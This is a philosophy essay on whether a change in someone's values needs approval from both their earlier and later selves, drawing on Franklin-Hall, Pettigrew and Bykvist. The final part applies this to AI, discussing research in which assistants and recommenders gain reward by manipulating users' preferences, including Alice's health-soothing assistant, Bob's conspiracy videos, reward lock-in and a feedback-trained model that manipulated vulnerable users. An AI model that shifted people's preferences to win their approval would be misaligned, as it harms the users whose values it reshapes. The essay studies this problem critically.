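Franklin-Hall (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024) repeats Richard Brandt's example of a six-year-old who decides that he would like to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday. When the day comes, he does not want to, and few people would think that he should ride it anyway. Derek Parfit found it hard to believe that his youthful desire to be a poet gave him a reason to write poems after the desire had gone, even though it had not been conditional on his continuing to want it. These examples concern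 desires, which may carry less authority than considered values, but they show that an attitude does not have lasting authority just because it came first.

A test that requires only the prior self's approval allows some changes. A timid man who wishes he were bolder can approve of becoming bolder. But he judges each change by the values he already has, however he acquired them. If he grew up in a cult, the cult's values will determine how he may depart from them. The test protects his present outlook only because it came first, though it may be as much the product of manipulation as the one he would have after Rawls's treatment.

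Even Mill limited what people could impose on their later selves. He held that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Dworkin thinks the main reason is to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices. If so, respect for choice is a reason both to give the earlier self authority and to limit that authority.

### Revising a value and losing one

If neither self should always prevail, we need a way to tell when a later outlook has properly replaced an earlier one. Dementia makes this need pressing. Franklin-Hall describes Ms. Bell, who happily gives family heirlooms to neighbours and friends, although keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. Mr. Amato walks half-dressed around his care home and does not seem to mind, although he used to think privacy and propriety essential to a dignified life.

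We ordinarily take people's current values as our guide to what is good for them, and Franklin-Hall agrees that we should. He argues that values are partly beliefs about what is worthwhile, and people can revise their beliefs. If we weigh someone's old and new values together, as if they still held both, we fail to respect the fact that they have made up their mind. His argument does not assume that later judgements are always wiser.

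This reason applies only if the person has revised the old value. In Franklin-Hall's "Revision Model", that depends on whether they are answerable for the change, meaning it would make sense to ask them why they no longer hold the value. To be answerable, they must still be able to understand and appreciate what they used to care about. They need not have changed their mind deliberately, or even remember having held the value. Someone who was too busy to notice their ideals fading is still answerable if they could have reflected on them.

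Two of Franklin-Hall's examples show the difference between revising values and losing them. Don intended to remain a bachelor, but is now deeply satisfied with life as a husband and father. His old outlook feels alien to him, yet he can still see what appealed to him about life without family responsibilities, so he has revised his values. Mr. O'Connor, whose case comes from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, was a devout man who thought it wrong to withhold lifesaving treatment for any reason. Alzheimer's disease has eroded his capacity for complex reasoning, and most of his religious beliefs with it. Grieving for his wife, he now says that he is ready to die. If he can no longer understand his former convictions, he has lost them without rejecting them, and they still have some bearing on what is good for him.

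They do not automatically outweigh his present wishes. Ms. Bell's pleasure in giving things away matters too. When old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall proposes that we imagine the person as they were just before the illness, observing their present self with sympathy and knowing that they are about to take that self's place, and ask what they would want. The imagined person has the earlier self's ability to reason and some of the later self's knowledge of what life with dementia is like. The test combines information from both selves, but it is not two-sided because only the imagined person gives a verdict.

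The philosopher Emily Walsh objects that living with dementia may be a transformative experience, so a patient's new preferences may reflect something learned and not just something lost. Franklin-Hall agrees that carers should consider this possibility, but thinks they can sometimes tell the difference. He also concedes that the capacity to understand one's former values comes in degrees. Ullmann-Margalit's converts, who look back on their old lives as wicked, might be hard to classify, because some could explain exactly what used to attract them while others could give only a caricature.

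Franklin-Hall's theory concerns what is in a person's interests, not which value changes are acceptable, but it suggests a useful restriction on later approval. A changed self who cannot understand the old values cannot compare them with the new ones. Their contentment still matters to how well they are living, but it does not show that the change was an improvement. The restriction would not disqualify Deborah's later approval, because she will understand why she once wanted to wait, so in her case the test has to rely on her earlier judgement.

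### Why both approvals look better than one

The two selves can make different mistakes. The changed self knows the new life but may approve only because of the change. The prior self's approval cannot have come from the change, but it may rest on ignorance or on bad values acquired earlier. If we require both, each can block some mistakes that the other would allow. Deborah's prior self rejects the preference she would acquire by conceiving now. A recruit who is eager to become tougher may approve beforehand and then hate who he has become in the army. Pettigrew considers the same repair for nudges, though he later finds a fault in it.

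Some invented figures show what the second approval adds. Suppose again that changed selves approve of 95 out of 100 good value changes and 90 out of 100 bad ones, and that prior selves approve of 60 and 30. If the two judgements are independent, the rules accept the following numbers of changes.

| Who must approve | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed self only | 95 | 90 |
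| Prior self only | 60 | 30 |
| Both selves | 57 | 27 |

Compared with asking only the changed self, requiring approval from both selves excludes 63 more bad changes, but also 38 more good ones. The prior self accounts for nearly all of these exclusions, because the changed self approves of almost everything. If people regretted bad changes more often, so that changed selves approved of only 40 of the 100 bad changes, the two-sided test would accept 12 bad changes instead of 27, and still accept 57 good ones. The changed self's approval is therefore worth requiring mainly when a bad change would leave the person able to regret it.

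## Is approval both before and after enough?

A person can approve of a choice both before and after making it and still be worse off for it, as Pettigrew (2023) argues in the published version of *Nudging for changing selves*. Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" standard uses only people's judgments after a nudge. Pettigrew considers a "natural tweak" that makes the test two-sided by also using their judgments beforehand, so that a nudge is acceptable only if they would be happy with it both times.

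The tweak gives the answer he wants in Happy Parent. If the contented child-free person were nudged into adopting, they would be glad of it once they had a child but would have objected beforehand, so the nudge fails the tweaked test.

### When both selves prefer the worse life

In Pettigrew's counterexample, Unhappy Parent, someone who wants to adopt thinks highly of both parenthood and child-free life, but slightly prefers parenthood. If they stay child-free, they will keep these values and mildly regret their choice. If they adopt, they will come to think little of their life as a parent, and even less of the child-free life they could have had. Pettigrew assigns illustrative numbers in both cases, with higher numbers for lives the person values more.

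| Case and time | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

In Unhappy Parent, both selves prefer parenthood, by 128 to 120 before and 12 to 8 after, so the tweaked test accepts a nudge towards adoption. But Pettigrew thinks this person would do better to stay child-free. They would then have a life they value at 120, with a slight regret, instead of one they value at 12.

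He takes this type of case from Bykvist's *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), which argues that the only feelings about a life that count are those people have while leading it. On this view, the unhappy parent's low opinion of the child-free life does not matter, because the parent would not hold that opinion while living it.

Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* makes the same point with a cafeteria that offers two menus, each starting with a pill that alters the diner's tastes. The first pill makes diners love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, but the ice cream more, and the dessert is sorbet. The second makes them hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and the dessert is ice cream. Diners will prefer ice cream to sorbet whichever menu they choose, yet they should obviously choose the first, because they will love the dessert they get.

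A later self's preference ranks two lives by that self's standards, but it doesn't show how much the person values the life they actually have. According to Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a theory of well-being risks incoherence if it uses people's preferences to rank their possible lives and their desires to measure how good each life is. In Unhappy Parent, both selves prefer parenthood, but the person would value the child-free life, if they were living it, far more than they value life as a parent.

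A defender of the two-sided test could reply that Pettigrew asks the two selves about the wrong thing. Both approve of adopting, but they may not approve of the change in values that comes with it. Someone who looks forward to parenthood would hardly want to become someone who thinks little of it, and the unhappy parent may well wish that life still seemed as valuable as it used to. If so, neither self endorses the value change, and a test of whether they endorse it gives the right answer.

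A counterexample to that version must involve someone who welcomes the loss. A novice might join a severe religious order hoping to stop caring about his own life, succeed, and be glad. Both selves would endorse the change, although he would value his life much less than before. But whether this has gone badly for him is debatable, so the case is less decisive than Pettigrew's. Unhappy Parent therefore shows that double approval of a choice is not sufficient, but it does less to rule out that double approval of a value change is sufficient.

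### Averaging over a whole life

Pettigrew still requires approval at both times but changes the utilities each self uses to decide whether to approve. The numbers in the table are local utilities, which represent how much one self, at one time, values a whole possible life. Pettigrew thinks people should make decisions using global utilities instead. The global utility of a possible life is a weighted average of the local utilities that the person's selves would assign to it if the person lived it.

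His reason is that the self who happens to be in charge chooses on behalf of all the others. He compares this self to the head of an activist collective whose members have different aims, or to a chief executive who will later hand the company to someone else. Such a leader may give their own opinion extra weight but should not ignore everyone else's.

Suppose the child-free person in Happy Parent gives three-quarters of the weight to their present self and one-quarter to the parent they would become. The global utility of adopting is then (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38. This is higher than the global utility of staying child-free, which is 12 because their values would not change and they would keep rating that life at 12.

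With the same weights, adopting in Unhappy Parent has a global utility of (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, compared with 120 for staying child-free. Adopting therefore scores lower, even though both selves prefer it by their local utilities.

Pettigrew's revised test requires global utilities to favour the nudge both before and after. He expects people to keep giving most weight to their current self. If we reverse the weights after the person adopts, the totals are 98 against 12 in Happy Parent and 41 against 120 in Unhappy Parent. The test therefore accepts the first nudge and rejects the second at both times. In keeping with Bykvist's principle, the sums do not include the parents' ratings of the child-free life, 4 and 8.

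This repair deals with Unhappy Parent, but it makes the test less like asking people what they think. If asked whether they preferred their life to the one they gave up, the unhappy parent would say yes. Under the revised test they count as disapproving, because 41 is less than 120. Pettigrew can answer that they ought to speak for all their selves, not only the present one. But much of the appeal of consulting people was that they could judge by their own values, and under the revised test they must judge partly by values they no longer hold or do not yet hold.

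### How little weight it takes

The revised test also reverses the verdict on Happy Parent. Pettigrew introduced the case as one in which the nudge seems illegitimate, and he proposed the tweak because it ruled out the nudge. But he concludes from the sums that the government could legitimately nudge this person to adopt.

This conclusion holds even if the changed self gets much less than a quarter of the weight. If its weight is *w*, adopting has a global utility of 8(1 − *w*) + 128*w*, which exceeds 12 whenever *w* is more than 1/30. So a child-free person who gives the future parent just 4 per cent of the weight counts as approving of adoption, even though by their present values they would rather not adopt.

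Under the original two-sided test, the prior self could veto a change because it preferred its present life. Under the revised test, that preference is only one input, and the prior self can block the change only by giving the changed self almost no weight. Pettigrew allows people to give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them, so some could still refuse in this way. But he thinks they normally owe every self at least some weight.

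The verdict is less secure when the numbers are closer together. If the happy parent valued parenthood at 20 instead of 128, the same weights would give adoption a score of 11 against 12 for the alternative, so adoption would lose. In Pettigrew's book, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She rates the police at 2 and conservation at 6, but police training would make her more conformist and raise her rating of the police to 18. She should join only if she gives her future self more than a quarter of the weight.

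The more enthusiastic the changed self is, the less weight it needs to outvote the prior self. If the happy parent valued parenthood at 1,280, a weight of about 1/318 would be enough. This brings back the problem of self-ratification, because the changed self can win even if its enthusiasm is merely an effect of the change.

Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes the prudent person as someone who acts to get what he wants but also, where possible, makes himself want what he gets. Bricker leaves open whether this is rational. Pettigrew points out how badly it could turn out in an oppressive society, where someone can either campaign for reform or learn to approve of the oppression. To put numbers on his example, suppose the person's past, present and future selves would all rate the reformed society at 6. The past and present selves rate the oppressive society at 2, but a future self who had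 learned to approve of it would rate it at 18. With equal weights, conforming scores (2 + 2 + 18) ÷ 3, or about 7.3, while campaigning scores 6.

Pettigrew finds this result intolerable. His main remedy is to give a self less weight the further its values are from the present self's. In the case of Fernando, who wants to pledge part of his pension to charity, a future self who objected more fiercely would count for less. This could stop an extreme self from dominating the average, but only if weight falls quickly enough. In Happy Parent, if the parent became ten times as enthusiastic, the parent's weight would have to fall by more than a factor of ten, or the prior self would have a worse chance of refusing. Pettigrew does not say how steeply the weight should fall, and a steep enough fall would restore the veto that averaging removed.

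### Comparing the ratings of different selves

The sums make sense only if a point on the prior self's scale is worth the same as a point on the changed self's. Suppose we divide both of the happy parent's ratings by ten, so that 4 and 128 become 0.4 and 12.8. The parent still prefers parenthood and would still accept the same gambles between possible lives, so the new numbers describe their preferences equally well. But adoption now scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 12.8) = 9.2, which is less than the alternative's 12. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging temperatures across the Earth using Celsius for one hemisphere and Fahrenheit for the other.

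R. A. Briggs raised this problem for changing selves in 2015. Paul has argued that people's preferences before and after a transformative experience are incommensurable, so a decision can rest on either set but not both. In 2019, Yoaav Isaacs objected to Pettigrew's approach on the grounds that an average of different utility functions is mathematically ill defined.

In his book, Pettigrew considers several ways to put the selves on a common scale and rejects most of them. One is to give every self's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. But then a man could raise the value of his lemon ice cream by imagining ever more horrible tortures, since each new worst outcome would push everything else up the scale. Another, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to imagine being each self in turn and ask which position we would prefer. This requires the kind of empathy that Paul thinks transformative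 experience makes impossible. A third is to look for outcomes that both selves value equally. Pettigrew doubts that there are any, because a fully described outcome includes whatever the person has changed their mind about.

His own solution compares gaps between values. Suppose the happy parent remembers that 120 points on their old scale separated a life they would have loved from one they would have dreaded. They judge that parenthood has risen in their estimation by the same amount, which takes it from 8 to 128. If they can also judge how far the child-free life has fallen, the two judgements place all of their new values on the old scale.

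This seems reasonable for rough comparisons. People who have recovered from depression can often say that everything matters more to them than it did a year ago. But the method requires people to remember accurately how strongly they used to feel, and before the choice, the prior self would have to predict the differences. Aneri probably could not tell whether she would later rate police work 17 or 19, yet with a quarter of the weight on her future self, that difference would decide her career.

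If ratings cannot be compared between selves at all, both Unhappy Parent and Pettigrew's replacement for double approval fail. We could multiply the unhappy parent's ratings by ten, turning 8 and 12 into 80 and 120, and the case would no longer look like a disaster. But the counterexample requires much less precision than the replacement. It requires only that a person could come to value their life far less than before while still preferring it to the alternative, and rough comparisons can establish that. So the case against double approval is stronger than the case for Pettigrew's replacement.

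People also have to estimate their future ratings before having the experience. The book gives invented figures in which 10 per cent of parents rate parenthood at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. If a prospective parent treats these percentages as their own chances, the expected rating is −0.8. It is negative even though seven parents in ten rate parenthood positively, because the other three rate it so low.

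Paul objects that people who decide by such statistics give up authorship of their choice. Pettigrew replies that they consult the statistics because other parents' experiences are evidence of how they would value parenthood. Someone who adopts the majority's moral opinions, by contrast, learns nothing about what they themselves think is right. This is a fair answer to the worry about evidence, but people can't learn from statistics about parents how much weight they should give to the parent they might become.

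### Weights that are unknown or not yet set

Pettigrew's theory limits the weights but doesn't determine them exactly. In his view, people owe more to future selves whom a decision will affect greatly, and to past selves whose sacrifices now benefit them. In his book, Blandine gave up time with her school friends to prepare for a life in music, then lost interest and wanted to study physics. Her years of study helped her win a university place, so he thinks she owes her musical past self some say in whether she accepts it. In Open for Debate, he concedes that such duties leave "a lot of wiggle room".

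To apply the revised test, a government would need to know people's weights. Pettigrew suggests looking at what they say and have chosen, and at what other people say and do. For example, someone might say that they do not recognise themselves in the parent they would become. If people who say such things usually give their future selves little weight, the government has evidence that this person will too. He points out that officials already need similar information to judge nudges towards saving for a pension.

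In extreme cases like Happy Parent, almost any weight above zero favors adoption, so the government could be confident of the verdict without learning much about the person. This is an uncomfortable feature of a test meant to protect people from having their values changed against their wishes.

Many people have never decided how much their future selves should count. For them, Pettigrew uses the weights they would choose if they considered the matter. A nudge towards adoption is illegitimate if those weights would have favoured staying child-free. It may be legitimate if they would have favoured adoption, because the government is then shaping people's aims as they would have shaped them themselves.

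The evidence for this would mostly be statistical, and some would object that relying on it treats people as members of a type instead of as free individuals. Pettigrew answers that we can predict that nearly everyone will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain without denying that they choose freely. His example works because people have an obvious reason to prefer pleasure. There is no equally obvious reason to give a future parent 2 per cent of the weight rather than 10, so it is less clear that there is any fact about what an undecided person would choose. Pettigrew concludes that governments will find the necessary knowledge "hard to come by".

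### When one self finds another abhorrent

Pettigrew allows an exception to the duty to give every self some weight. People may give no weight to a self whose values they consider morally abhorrent. He imagines having once valued eating meat and now finding it morally unacceptable. His present self could then ignore his past self's wishes. The exception would also allow a reformer to ignore a future self who had learned to approve of oppression.

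If each self finds the other abhorrent, each may consult only its own values. Global utilities then match local ones, and the revised test becomes the original tweak again. For example, a member of a violent racist movement might be able to enter a programme that would make him a committed anti-racist. His present and future selves would despise each other. He would approve of the change afterwards but refuses it beforehand, so it fails the test. The test would also reject the opposite change, from anti-racist to racist, because it relies on what each self finds abhorrent, and each finds the other abhorrent.

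The result is different if only one self is intolerant. Suppose a tolerant woman rates her present life at 12 and life in a strict sect at 8, but would rate sect life at 128 if she joined. She thinks the sect's values odd but not abhorrent, so she gives her future self a quarter of the weight, and joining scores 38 while staying scores 12. After joining, she finds her former tolerance abhorrent and gives it no weight, so joining passes again. If she later considers leaving, she may give no weight to the tolerant person she would become, and so refuse. The exception therefore makes it easier to adopt an intolerant outlook than to give one up.

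We could avoid this by discounting only values that really are abhorrent, whatever the selves think of them. Pettigrew's book suggests something like this when it discusses giving no weight to selves with "impermissible" values. But then someone has to decide which values are impermissible, so much of the moral judgement comes from outside the two selves.

### When the prior self was already misled

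Both approvals may also be unreliable because someone influenced the person before the test began. Pettigrew considers a worker who cares little about his retirement because an apparent expert has told him that the research supports this attitude. The worker would reject the attitude if he saw the actual arguments. Pettigrew's test can correct for this because it is based on what people would say if they had all the relevant evidence, so the worker's hypothetical approval of saving more counts instead of his misinformed refusal.

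Better evidence may not help if the earlier influence changed what the person values. For example, a group befriends a lonely student and spends a year teaching her to value obedience above everything else. It then invites her to take vows that will make her even more obedient. She understands exactly what the vows involve and wants to take them, and afterwards she is glad she did. She approves of the change both before and after, so it passes the two-sided test. But the group produced both approvals, so requiring both is little better than requiring one.

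The student may also be reasoning well. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues that people can reason well while responding to a nudge, and that this creates a distinct danger of manipulation. The designers of a nudge can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. If so, finding no errors in the student's logic would not show that her approval was free of the group's influence.

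Averaging does not necessarily protect her either. Suppose she rated obedience at 2 and an independent life at 12, on a common scale, before she met the group. After a year with them she rates obedience at 10 and independence at 6, and after the vows she would rate obedience at 15. If all three selves have equal weight, taking the vows scores (2 + 10 + 15) ÷ 3 = 9. Declining scores (12 + 6 + 6) ÷ 3 = 8, assuming she would keep her present values. The average includes her original self, but the two selves the group created outweigh it.

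We might instead consult the student as she was before she met the group. She would probably have refused, which seems the right result. But many of her values had already come from her parents, friends and teachers. Pettigrew notes that nobody is the sole author of their aims, and that everyone's choices start from some aims they did not choose. If we reject every prior self whom other people have shaped, we will have no prior self to consult.

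We also can't discount approval simply because it did not come from reasoning. Pettigrew's book describes Brenda, an atheist who is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* that she returns to it every day of her trip and finds God. On the way home, she is fatally injured and asks for a priest. Pettigrew contrasts her with Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest only when he is terrified of dying. Neither was persuaded by an argument, but Pettigrew thinks that Brenda's values have really changed and that she may act on them, while Bill's underlying values have not changed and fear is tempting him to act against them.

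Many liberals, following Gerald Dworkin, say that people's aims are their own if they endorse them after reflecting on how they acquired them. Pettigrew points out that this test would not rule out a nudge into parenthood, since the happy parent can reflect on the nudge and still endorse the result. The student could also reflect on the group's influence and endorse her new values, and might say that the group rescued her from loneliness. Pettigrew thinks the nudge is wrong because the government uses its power to shape its citizens' aims, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. A similar complaint applies to the group if it had great power over the lonely student, even if she never came to agree with that complaint.

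## What happens when the test becomes a rule for an AI system?

A chatbot or recommender system can influence someone every day for years, much as the group influenced the lonely student, even if nobody planned it. Developers commonly train these systems to satisfy users. A system can do this by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, and the training may reward both equally.

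*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of the assistant's influence, though it would have horrified her at the start. Self-ratification is more dangerous here than in ordinary life because the training favours whatever changes produce approval.

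Experiments suggest that this is a practical concern. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described further training a safety-trained language model to earn a thumbs-up from users. Its scores rose, but in rare cases it manipulated particular users. One user profile, Pedro, included a methamphetamine addiction. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) reported on UK AI Security Institute studies with nearly 100,000 participants. Over time, people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A system that measured success by how often they came back would have counted this as an improvement.

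### A model of changing preferences

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. This model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The standard model has a single reward function that never changes.

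Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of reward functions, and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. They write *θ* for a person's cognitive state, meaning everything in the person that affects how they rate what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. *Θ* is the set of cognitive states the person could reach. If action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*, then R*θ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the score someone in cognitive state *θ* gives that step. A transition function, T, gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state, so an action can change the world, the person or both.

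In the model, a person in one cognitive state can rate any step, including steps that happen when they are in a different state. For example, they can rate today how a system would treat them next year, after their preferences have changed. But the model does not specify which state's ratings the system should follow. If no policy gets the highest total rating from every reachable cognitive state, the case is "normatively ambiguous", and designers have to choose which state's ratings count.

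### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy videos, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state or leaves him in it. Carroll and colleagues give the two Bobs these ratings.

| Who is rating | Doing nothing | Showing videos |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
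| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy videos, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he lost interest. Which policy gets the highest total score over three steps depends on whose ratings count.

| Whose ratings count | Always do nothing | Always show videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start, for every step | 30 | −300 |
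| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end, for every step | 30 | 300 |

The system should leave him alone if it follows his initial preferences, but show him the videos if it follows his preferences at each moment. The first video loses 100 points because he is still his natural self when he sees it, and each later one gains 100. Over two steps, the videos would score 0 and inaction 20, so the videos score higher only over three or more steps. Over a hundred steps, they score 9,800 and inaction 1,000.

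His final preferences favour influence even if there is only one step, because the system can turn him into someone who rates that step at 100 instead of 10. Following those preferences amounts to a one-sided test that requires only the changed self's approval, and it gives the system the most freedom to manipulate him.

Each of the three approaches resembles an existing method. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use people's reactions at the time. When developers train a language model on human feedback, people usually rate its answers after reading them, which is closer to using final preferences. This may help explain sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Developers can also learn someone's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them, which is closer to using initial preferences.

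The problem with moment-to-moment preferences does not depend on Bob's numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two possible cognitive states, no chance events and irreversible influence. Suppose the influenced person would give higher average scores in the long run than the uninfluenced person could ever give. Influence then becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead, because the initial loss happens once and the gains continue indefinitely.

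Making the system short-sighted removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but reduces users' trust over time, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly for this reason. But a system with a longer horizon could also learn to make people addicted.

### Preferences that the system locks in

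Using Bob's initial preferences gives the right answer only because he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, showing him videos over three steps scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300. If he lost interest halfway through, the system would still use his earlier ratings, so its best policy would be to renew his interest.

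Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Updating the system's record of his preferences might not help, because as long as the videos keep him a conspiracy theorist, he will keep asking for more. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of Charlie, a user who endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot might encourage these ways of thinking even though Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

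Lock-in takes the prior self's authority to an extreme, because a system that follows a person's initial preferences has no point at which it stops. A friend who keeps someone's car keys after a party, by contrast, will return them in the morning. The "initial" preferences are also just the ones the person happened to have when the developers collected their data.

### The poet who gets what he wanted

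Following someone's initial preferences can also change them into a person who dislikes the result. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

A system that uses Derek's initial ratings will encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it can. He then rates each step of his new life at −10, but the system ignores these ratings because it still uses the ones he gave when he was ambitious. We could lower the new ratings further, making him as unhappy as we like, without changing the system's best policy.

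If the system follows Derek's final preferences instead, its best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him. Presumably this returns him to his ambitious state in time to rate highly the years he disliked while living them. A system that has to satisfy only the final self can do better by choosing which self that will be.

Derek and Bob fail a two-sided test for different reasons. Natural Bob objects to the videos before he sees them, whereas Derek objects to being a poet only once he is one. A rule that protects both men has to consider earlier and later objections.

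### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that every self must consider the AI system at least as good as having no system. They want to allow helpful influence without having to specify which kinds are legitimate, a question that the researcher Nora Ammann has raised.

Write *π* for a policy and *π₀* for the policy of always doing nothing. EU*θ*(*π*) is the expected total score of policy *π* when someone in cognitive state *θ* rates every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

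EU*θ*(*π*) ≥ EU*θ*(*π₀*) for every *θ* in *Θ*.

Inaction always meets this condition because it is as good as itself. Carroll and colleagues also require Pareto efficiency, to avoid settling for inaction when something better is available. An unambiguously desirable policy is Pareto efficient if no other unambiguously desirable policy scores at least as high for every *θ* and higher for at least one. Their ParetoUD objective is to find a policy that meets both conditions.

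For Bob, inaction is the only such policy. Suppose a policy shows him videos on *k* out of *n* steps. Natural Bob gives it 10(*n* − *k*) − 100*k* = 10*n* − 110*k* points, compared with 10*n* for inaction, so he objects unless *k* is 0. For example, one video in a thousand steps lowers his total from 10,000 to 9,890. Influenced Bob gives the policy 200*k* − 100*n* points, compared with −100*n* for inaction, so he would accept any number of videos. A policy that shows videos at random also fails, by the same calculation with *k* as the expected number of videos.

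Raising influenced Bob's enthusiasm from 100 to a million would not change this, because natural Bob would still have a veto. Under Pettigrew's averaging, by contrast, a sufficiently enthusiastic changed self could outvote the prior self. The rule also needs no common scale for the two selves, because it compares each self's ratings only with that self's other ratings. If we multiplied all of influenced Bob's scores by ten, every policy that passed before would still pass.

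However, Pettigrew's counterexample to double approval also applies to the rule. If the two selves in Unhappy Parent are the only reachable ones, then under the rule a system that nudges the person towards adoption counts as unambiguously desirable, even though they would value their life far more if they stayed child-free.

Carroll and colleagues give an example that makes a stronger case for following the two selves when they agree. A person at first rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves would rather the system never influenced them. But if the person's ratings at each of three steps are added up, influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while inaction throughout scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the preference both selves share.

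Bykvist's principle counts only the feelings people have about a life while leading it. It seems to favour influence here, as it favoured staying child-free in Unhappy Parent. Whether that is plausible depends on what the higher scores mean. If the influenced person's life really is much better, the shared objection looks like a mistake. But if the person has only started scoring more generously, the influence has achieved nothing.

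### Eight ways to decide whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare ParetoUD with seven other objectives. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob and for Derek. Bob's policies are for the case where he starts out uninterested and there are at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each step | Show videos | Do nothing |
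| Final reward | The last self, for every step | Show videos | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The first self, for every step | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, but the system must not alter how preferences would evolve | Do nothing | Do nothing |
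| Myopic reward | The current self, one step ahead | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self, each with a veto | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Natural shifts reward avoids locking people into their first preferences because it uses the preferences they would have developed without the system's influence. But Derek would keep wanting to be a poet without that influence, so the system still encourages him. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding all influence, which would also rule out a tutor who gets a student interested in something new. Privileged reward works well if the designers choose the right self, but that choice is the problem they were trying to solve.

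Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious. They suspect there may be no definitive answer to which policy is best when preferences change. But they are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

Their examples support the charge of bad influence better than the charge of excessive caution. In the five invented cases they grade, they never mark a policy produced by ParetoUD or constrained real-time reward as clearly undesirable, and they consider inaction right for both Bob and Derek. The more convincing evidence of excessive caution comes from systems such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Their main purpose may be to influence people, so a rule that permits them only to do nothing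 amounts to advice not to build them.

Another of the five cases suggests that no formula based on these ratings could always be right. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energise her. While tired, she does not want nudges, but once energised, she wants them even for times when she is tired. Her ratings match Bob's exactly, with nudges in place of videos. Many people would think that the trainer should nudge Diana but the system should leave Bob alone. An objective that depends only on the ratings and on how actions change them must treat both cases alike.

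A fuller description might distinguish the two cases, for instance by recording that the videos mislead Bob while the exercise improves Diana's health. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could include everything relevant. Without such information, a two-sided test also gives the same verdict in both cases, because each person's prior self objects and changed self approves.

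### How this differs from asking two selves

A two-sided test requires approval from two selves, whereas unambiguous desirability requires it from every self the person could become under any policy, including policies that nobody intends to use. Suppose a pupil rates lessons from an AI tutor at 10 and no lessons at 0. After learning something, she would rate them at 20 and 0, so both selves favour the lessons. But the tutor could also flatter her instead of teaching her, and turn her into someone who despises study and rates lessons at −5. Because this third self is possible, the lessons are not unambiguously desirable, even if the tutor would never create her.

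The more ways a system has to change people, the more possible selves can object and the less the system is allowed to do. This precaution is attractive if we do not know how the system will behave. It is harder to justify if we do know, because hypothetical victims of manipulation can block changes that the actual person would welcome both before and after.

The rule also compares policies with inaction, so the verdict depends on what counts as inaction. This is unclear for a recommender system, which has to show people something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If a company had already filled Bob's feed with conspiracy videos and we treated that feed as the default, influenced Bob could veto every attempt to remove them, even though the same ratings kept the videos out under the previous default.

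Approval is weaker here than in most versions of the two-sided test. A self that is indifferent between a policy and inaction counts as accepting the policy. The ratings are also whatever the best available preference-learning technique would infer from the person in that state, and current techniques pick up moods and cravings along with considered values. Diana may veto a nudge only because she is tired, not because she would refuse it on reflection.

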